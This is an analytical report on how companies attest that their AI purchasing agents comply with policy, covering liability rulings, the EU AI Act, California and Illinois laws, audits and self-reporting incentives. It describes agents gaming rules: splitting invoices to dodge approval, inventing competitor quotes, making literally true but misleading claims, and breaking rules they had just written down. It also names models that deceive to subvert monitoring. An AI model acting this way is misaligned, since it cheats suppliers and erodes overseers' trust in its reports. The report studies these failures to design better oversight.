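
The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially. An employee represented Air Canada, which didn't explain why it shouldn't be liable or what kind of chatbot it used. Still, Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the result as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

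In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT statement that he had embezzled money. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the output could be wrong and to the disbelief of the journalist who received the statement. The manufacturer could add a similar warning to its agent's emails, although the warning would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the agent is compliant.

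California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case.

An attestation can contain statements by several parties. If the agent writes "hardware-verified" in an email, a court would probably treat the words as the manufacturer's. The chip maker vouches only for the hash, so it hasn't said anything false if the agent then lies.

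### Declaring conformity under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to make a formal declaration, rather than only holding them to statements they make voluntarily. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Buying bearings isn't a high-risk use, so suppose the manufacturer also builds an agent to screen job applicants.

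The manufacturer would then be the "provider", the company that develops the system or puts it into use under its own name. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess most of the listed uses by "internal control", without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess compliance). Biometric systems can be an exception. Under internal control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process matches the documentation.

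The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity, which must state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to DATUREX's copy of Article 47, drawing up the declaration also makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance with the requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The declaration therefore doesn't claim that the screening agent followed the manufacturer's hiring policy with every applicant.

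National market surveillance authorities can check the declaration. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to them, under an article quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, so a rejected applicant could report the screening agent. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A July 2026 amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, lets the office inspect premises, appoint outside experts, demand access to systems and order companies to preserve documents.

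Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach their obligations. *Article 99*, a copy of the penalty rules, lists fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority. The limits are lower for smaller companies. The fines for misleading answers apply only to what a company tells authorities and notified bodies, so other laws have to cover false assurances to customers.

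The screening agent doesn't have to meet the requirements yet. The amending regulation moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement doesn't name the section on declarations, so that section applies from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the manufacturer has nothing to declare conformity with until the requirements apply.

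The requirements don't apply to a system already in use before the deadline unless its design changes significantly. The manufacturer could argue that a new system prompt isn't a design change, even though two added sentences reversed most of one model's choices in the toner experiment.

### Compliance with one's own framework

California's SB 53 is closer to policy attestation because it covers what a company says about following its own rules. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it could cover the company that supplies the purchasing agent's model but not the manufacturer.

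California's frontier AI law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about a company's compliance with its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). ZwillGen lists the ban on false claims about the framework as a duty of large developers.

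California's attorney general enforces the law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. BillTrack50 lists a maximum civil penalty of $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

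Since the developer writes the framework, it can also make compliance easy. A developer that promised only to "consider" outside testing could commission none and still truthfully claim compliance.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Without the report, the state would be unlikely to learn of an incident that happened during internal use.

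### The US government's software form

From 2024, software companies could sign a federal form, worded with the help of lawyers, to attest that they followed a set of secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached government agencies through a supplier's software.

The *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, require a signature from the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. Earlier drafts allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* reports that an industry coalition had objected to the burden on companies with many products.

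The signatory attests that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of the practices. Some of the practices are also qualified. For example, the company makes a "good-faith effort" to keep its supply chain trustworthy and records where its components come from "to the greatest extent feasible". These qualifications make the attestation easier to sign honestly, but also harder to prove false. The form covers how the company develops software, so a serious flaw in the software doesn't make the attestation false.

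The form's best feature is that it binds the company for future versions of the product and requires it to notify the agencies if it stops following the practices. A manufacturer could make the same promise about its purchasing agent, which would help with the problem of old test results.

An agency could accept an approved outside assessor's report in place of the signature. A company that couldn't attest to every practice could still sell its software if it listed the gaps, described how it was reducing the risks and submitted a plan to fix them. Wilfully making a false statement could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which carries up to five years in prison. CISA estimated that completing the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the time to gather the data, which leaves little time to investigate whether every statement is true.

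On 23 January, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the government-wide requirement for the form, though agencies may still choose to use it. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, argued that the process was unproven and had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". That criticism would apply to any attestation that takes effort without changing what a company does. But Vought's memo gives no evidence on how often the signed forms were false, or whether the companies that signed them became more secure.

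### True statements that mislead

The manufacturer can mislead the supplier without making a false statement. "Every payment above $5,000 had two approvals" is true if the agent split a $9,800 invoice into two payments of $4,900. "A policy engine running in protected hardware evaluated every payment" is true even if the engine was in advisory mode and let forbidden payments through.

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, can apply to such statements. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. It has also acted on behalf of small businesses, so the supplier might qualify for protection.

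The claim about the policy engine would probably fail this test, because a reasonable supplier would assume that the engine blocks what the rules forbid. But the supplier can't sue under the Act, and the commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The commission normally obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. State laws on deception and fraud may allow the supplier to sue.

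Perjury law is much more lenient toward misleading statements that are literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because the answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

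Before relying on an attestation, the supplier should ask specific follow-up questions, such as whether any payment went through that the rules would have blocked, and whether the agent split any invoice. It is easier to prove that a specific answer was false than that the word "compliant" was misleading. Better still, the supplier could have the manufacturer promise in the contract to honour any order its agent places, whether or not two managers approved it.

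### When reporting a violation pays

All these rules depend partly on companies admitting violations that nobody else has found. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard law professors, analysed when they will do so in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let p be the probability that someone detects an unreported violation, F the fine if they do, and r the penalty for a violation the company reports itself. A company that stays silent pays pF on average, so one that cares only about the average cost will report if:

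r ≤ pF

Suppose a regulator detects one in five of the unapproved payments the manufacturer conceals and fines it $50,000 for each one detected. Concealing a payment then costs the manufacturer $10,000 on average. If the penalty for a reported violation is $8,000, the manufacturer saves an average of $2,000 by reporting.

Kaplow and Shavell show that a regulator can set the fine for violators who report themselves, r, at or just below the expected fine for those who don't, pF, where p is the probability of being caught and F is the fine if caught. This causes almost no loss of deterrence, because violators who report pay about as much as they would have paid on average. The regulator also saves the cost of finding them, and they face a certain fine instead of an uncertain one. These advantages disappear as p approaches zero.

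| Chance of detection | Highest penalty at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | $10,000 |
| 5% | $2,500 |
| 1% | $500 |
| 0.1% | $50 |
| 0 | $0 |

If the chance of detection were 1%, the regulator would have to cut the penalty for a reported violation to $500. If paying the invoice without approval avoided a $600 late fee, the manufacturer would gain by breaking the rule and then reporting it. If the chance of detection were 0.1%, the fine would have to be $10 million to keep the average penalty at $10,000. That is ten times SB 53's maximum and might bankrupt the manufacturer. OpenAI's confession training avoids this conflict by not penalising the admission, but a regulator that waived the penalty for every reported violation would deter very little.

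The purchasing agent's two rules are at opposite ends of this table. Bank records can expose an unapproved payment, but a supplier has almost no way to learn that a competitor's quote was invented. Self-reporting is therefore least likely for breaches of the honesty rule, which are the ones the supplier most needs to hear about.

A separate fine for lying, G, raises the average cost of concealment to p(F + G), but this cost still falls as the chance of exposure, p, falls. Suppose an authority asks a company about a violation with a maximum EU fine of €15 million, and lying about it carries a maximum fine of another €7.5 million. If the authority imposes the maximum fines, admitting the violation costs €15 million and being caught lying costs €22.5 million, so lying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. In practice, the authority can make honesty more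 attractive by lowering the fine for companies that cooperate.

The fine may not be the main cost of reporting. If the manufacturer would also lose $20,000 in orders once customers heard of the violation, silence would cost 20% of $70,000 on average, or $14,000. Reporting would cost at least $20,000, so the manufacturer would stay silent even if there were no penalty for reporting. A regulator could change this by keeping some reports confidential, but then the supplier wouldn't hear of the violation either.

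The condition also assumes that the manufacturer knows about the violation. An agent can break a rule without anyone noticing, and a duty to report known violations gives the manufacturer a reason not to look. Wording such as "to the best of my knowledge" has the same effect unless the manufacturer also states in the declaration what it did to look for violations.

### A signed log in a dispute

Keeping a signed log of the agent's actions can seem to be against the manufacturer's financial interest because it makes violations easier to detect. If the log raises the chance of detection from 1% to 40%, the average cost of concealing a $50,000 violation rises from $500 to $20,000.

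But having no records is also risky in a dispute. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers rejected the contract defence and drew an adverse inference about the fare, assuming that the airline would have produced any favourable evidence it had. He accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight. A manufacturer with no approval records could face the same assumption.

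Suppose suppliers dispute 100 of the agent's claims of approval, of which 90 were true. If the manufacturer has no log and tribunals believe it half the time, it loses 50 cases. With a log that tribunals accept, it loses only the ten where the claim was false. The log helps as long as the share of false claims is lower than the share of cases the manufacturer would otherwise lose. Logging therefore favours manufacturers whose agents mostly comply, although those with worse agents may prefer to keep no log and hope that few suppliers complain.

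A log that includes the agent's reasoning can be more damaging to the manufacturer, because agents often write down a rule before breaking it, as they did in Unfinished-Bench. If the manufacturer had such a passage in its log and kept declaring that the agent complied, it would struggle to claim good faith.

The EU will require high-risk AI systems to automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* gives the same minimum for companies that use the systems. The logging duty starts with the other postponed requirements.

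For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends. A provider that deletes its logs after six months might hide a violation, but it might also lose the only evidence that it complied.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to show conformance when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The screening agent's log might show that a manager approved a rejection at 4:02pm, but not whether the manager had read the application.

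The signature helps the supplier more than the manufacturer. If the log shows a payment with only one approval, a tribunal can believe it without trusting the manufacturer, which had no reason to invent evidence against itself. An entry with two approvals is less convincing, because the manufacturer holds the signing key and could have signed a false entry. To use the log in its own defence, the manufacturer needs a timestamp from an outside party that predates the dispute, and approvals that the managers signed themselves.

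## Who sets the policy, audits the claim and pays the auditor

Even a timestamped log with signed approvals shows only that the purchasing agent followed its policy, and the manufacturer could have written a policy that permits almost anything. The bearing supplier therefore needs to know who chose the rules as well as who checked that the agent followed them.

### Who writes the rules

The operator knows its own business best. The manufacturer can tell which payments are routine, and it can close a loophole such as the split invoice on the day it finds one. But it can also choose rules that its agent already follows. Illinois accepts this risk for the largest AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to write, publish and follow its own framework for catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds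 for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer set the thresholds.

An industry body could write one policy for all purchasing agents. A supplier could read it once and then compare the manufacturers that claim to follow it. People in the trade also know details that a legislator would miss. However, the members who vote on the rules also pay to comply with them, and the suppliers the rules protect may have no vote. Vendors can also have an interest, as OPAQUE does in TRACE.

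A regulator can impose a minimum standard on companies that would never volunteer for one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive calls for such a standard. Anthropic had backed disclosure laws such as SB 53, but Amodei now considers them insufficient. He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model. He compares this to aircraft inspection.

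The comparison is weaker for a rule such as "never mislead a supplier", because inspectors have no accepted test for it. Regulators are also slow to correct a bad rule. For purchasing agents, it would probably work best for an outside body to set minimum rules, such as two approvals above a fixed sum, and for each operator to add its own stricter ones.

### When silence counts against a company

If strong policies attract customers, companies that have them will want to publish them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that this can pressure other companies to publish theirs too, a process economists call unraveling.

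Suppose suppliers would give each manufacturer a yearly discount based on its policy if they could read it, and these discounts would be spread evenly between $0 and $3,000. If no manufacturer publishes its policy, suppliers can only offer everyone the average, $1,500. Every manufacturer whose policy is worth more than that gains by publishing it. The unpublished policies are then worth $750 on average, so manufacturers with policies worth more than $750 publish as well. This continues until only those with the weakest policies are silent, and suppliers can treat silence as a sign of the worst policy.

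This assumes that proof costs nothing. If it costs c, some manufacturers stay silent. Call the threshold t, so that everyone below t is silent and gets the average of that group, t/2. A manufacturer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If proof costs $600, the 40% of manufacturers whose policies are worth less than $1,200 stay silent. If it costs $1,500 or more, no manufacturer publishes, so silence carries no information.

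The argument also assumes that readers can tell a strong policy from a weak one. Suppose the suppliers who can do this account for a fraction f of the discount, and the rest give every manufacturer the same amount whatever it publishes. Publishing then affects only that fraction, so the threshold rises to 2c/f. At a cost of $100, the threshold is $200 if all suppliers can tell the difference and $800 if those who can account for a quarter of the discount. At a cost of $600 and the same quarter, it would be $4,800, so nobody would publish.

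Readers can also be too trusting when information is withheld. In a laboratory version of this game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders often withheld unfavourable information, and that receivers weren't suspicious enough when they did.

The manufacturer could easily let an auditor check the payment rule by comparing its approvals with its bank records, so the supplier should worry if the manufacturer refuses. The supplier has much less reason to worry if the manufacturer offers no proof for the honesty rule, because nobody can easily prove compliance with it. The manufacturer may also have an innocent reason to keep its policy secret, since the policy contains its $12 ceiling for bearings. But a zero-knowledge proof could show that the policy includes the two-approval rule without revealing the ceiling, so secrecy would not be a good reason to refuse that proof.

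The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) studies proofs between agents whose owners have never dealt with each other. Its launch post is dated 9 November 2026, and the centre has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British government research agency. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier's agent that makes claims to a manufacturer's agent about production, carbon emissions and finances, based on confidential records. The centre hypothesizes that cryptographic proofs will let agents reach agreements that humans, or agents without such proofs, would not.

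In the model's terms, CCTI hopes to lower c. It also plans ways for agents to assess evidence, which could raise f. But a proof about a company's emissions is only as reliable as the meter that recorded them, so the centre has to develop ways to tie data to its source.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Where no proof is available, an auditor has to check the facts, and the company being audited usually chooses and pays that auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what happens when the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

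In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, moved to a system with three changes:

1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which are known as back-checks.

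In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters reduced theirs. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all of them together.

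AI agents would have the same problem as the old system, because an auditor that wants a manufacturer's business next year has a reason to pass that manufacturer's agent this year. Suppose the contract is worth $40,000 and a proven false report would cost the auditor $250,000 in other work. If a second auditor repeats one audit in five and exposes 90% of the false reports it checks, a false report costs the first auditor $45,000 on average, which is more than the contract is worth, so the auditor does better financially by reporting honestly.

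Back-checks work less well for the honesty rule than for chimney measurements, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether an email is misleading. A different verdict therefore doesn't prove that the first was false. If the second auditor could expose only half of all false reports, the average cost of a false report would fall to $25,000, and the first auditor would be better off lying. The agent may also have a new prompt or new memories by the time the second auditor arrives, so a back-check would be possible only if the manufacturer kept the emails and a copy of the agent as the first auditor tested it.

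The effect on pollution may have no equivalent for AI agents. Gujarat's regulator could penalise or close a plant, which gave the worst polluters a reason to improve once the reports were accurate, whereas a bearing supplier can only take its business elsewhere. Random assignment also needs a large pool of competent auditors, and few people have experience auditing AI agents.

### Illinois, California and the White House Accord

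According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement the Illinois law's biggest departure from those of California and New York. The law firm Akerman writes that California and New York make developers publish a safety framework but have no clear way to verify that developers follow it.

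From 2028, the Illinois Act (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

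The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the auditor's most obvious incentive to lie, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The audit covers the developer's obligations on catastrophic risk, so it might cover the company that supplies the purchasing agent's model, but not the manufacturer's payment rule.

California regulates the auditors instead. Under the law set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 2029 must first register with the state. These audits examine the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary check of the manufacturer's honesty rule would probably not be covered. Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The report must list anything within the audit's scope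 that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. These disclosures would help a supplier more than a signature, because they show what a clean result doesn't cover.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. The law itself doesn't require any company to have an audit. The governor signed it together with SB 813, which, according to CIO Dive, establishes how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), sees the two laws as infrastructure for future audit requirements.

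The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Six AI companies signed it with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under its four commitments, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

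The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so an industry group would write the policy.

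| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The developer, whatever the result | Left open |
| How often | Every year | Every year | Left open |
| Who repeats the work | Independent engineers, at a random sample of plants | No provision | No provision |
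| Who gets the report | The regulator | The state and the public, with redactions | A board committee |

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there every week can notice changes a yearly audit would miss, such as a safeguard that the company switches off for a test. But if the company can end the arrangement at will, the evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The pledges would be worth more if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluators, and if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission.

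### Certificates for agents

The manufacturer is too small for any of these arrangements, but it could buy a certificate. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for them. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, announced in September 2026 that it was adding the standard to its product. A certifier that earns fees from the companies it passes has an incentive to be lenient. Insurance could improve the incentives, since an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if the audit was too lenient.

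The original 2025 version of AIUC-1 combined a yearly review by an outside auditor with technical tests at least every three months. Quarterly tests suit agents better than a yearly audit alone because agents' prompts and tools change often. But if an agent's prompt changes the day after a test, the new prompt could go untested for almost three months.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has drafted tiers of assurance for agents. STAR, its existing registry for cloud services, shows why the tier matters. At Level 1 the company fills in a questionnaire about itself, while Level 2 requires an outside assessment. A supplier who learned only that a company was "in the STAR registry" wouldn't know whether it had been audited or had only reported on itself. ERC-8354's mechanism tag is meant to prevent this confusion.

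Before relying on a certificate, the supplier should ask whether the assessor saw the agent's real emails and payments or only documents about its controls. It should also ask which policy the assessor used, because an agent can meet a general standard for security and reliability without having a two-approval rule.

### Objections to outside audits

The cost of an audit matters little for the companies that Illinois regulates. Even a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. Cost is a more serious objection for the manufacturer. If an invented quote costs a supplier $360, a $20,000 audit would have to prevent 56 such quotes to pay for itself. CCTI also argues that human auditors are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

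But an auditor doesn't have to review every deal. The accountants who already examine the manufacturer's books could check a sample of large payments for approvals at little extra cost. The model's provider could pay for one set of tests and share the results with thousands of operators, although each operator's prompt and tools would still need testing. These savings apply mostly to the payment rule, and a full audit of the honesty rule may never be worth the cost for small orders.

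Companies also object that audits expose trade secrets. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read material on its premises, and restrict copying and note-taking. The developer may also redact the published report, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. The enclaves in *Attestable Audits* go further by letting the auditor test a model without seeing its weights. These measures protect secrets, but readers of a heavily redacted report still have to trust the auditor's conclusion.

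Secrecy is harder to justify when it covers the rules themselves. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems. If outsiders can't read the framework, they can't tell how much passing the review means.

Small developers fear that audits will favour companies that can afford a compliance department. The usual response is to exempt them, as Illinois does with its $500 million threshold, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Large customers, for example, could still demand the same audit from every vendor. Revenue is also a poor measure of the risk to a particular supplier, since a small company's agent can make large payments. A better solution might be a cheap standard test for simple rules, with full audits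 only for agents that control large sums. Without an affordable way for small companies to prove compliance, suppliers can't tell whether a company that offers no proof is breaking the rules or just can't afford an audit.

According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative called an earlier draft of AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would lead to audits of questionable quality. A supporter of the bill replied that business couldn't function without audited financial statements.

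The comparison supports having auditors, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor can check the payment rule without an AI standard, because bank records and signed approvals settle most cases. The Chamber is largely right about the honesty rule, though. Until auditors agree on what counts as misleading, two registered auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same emails, and the manufacturer could hire the more lenient one.
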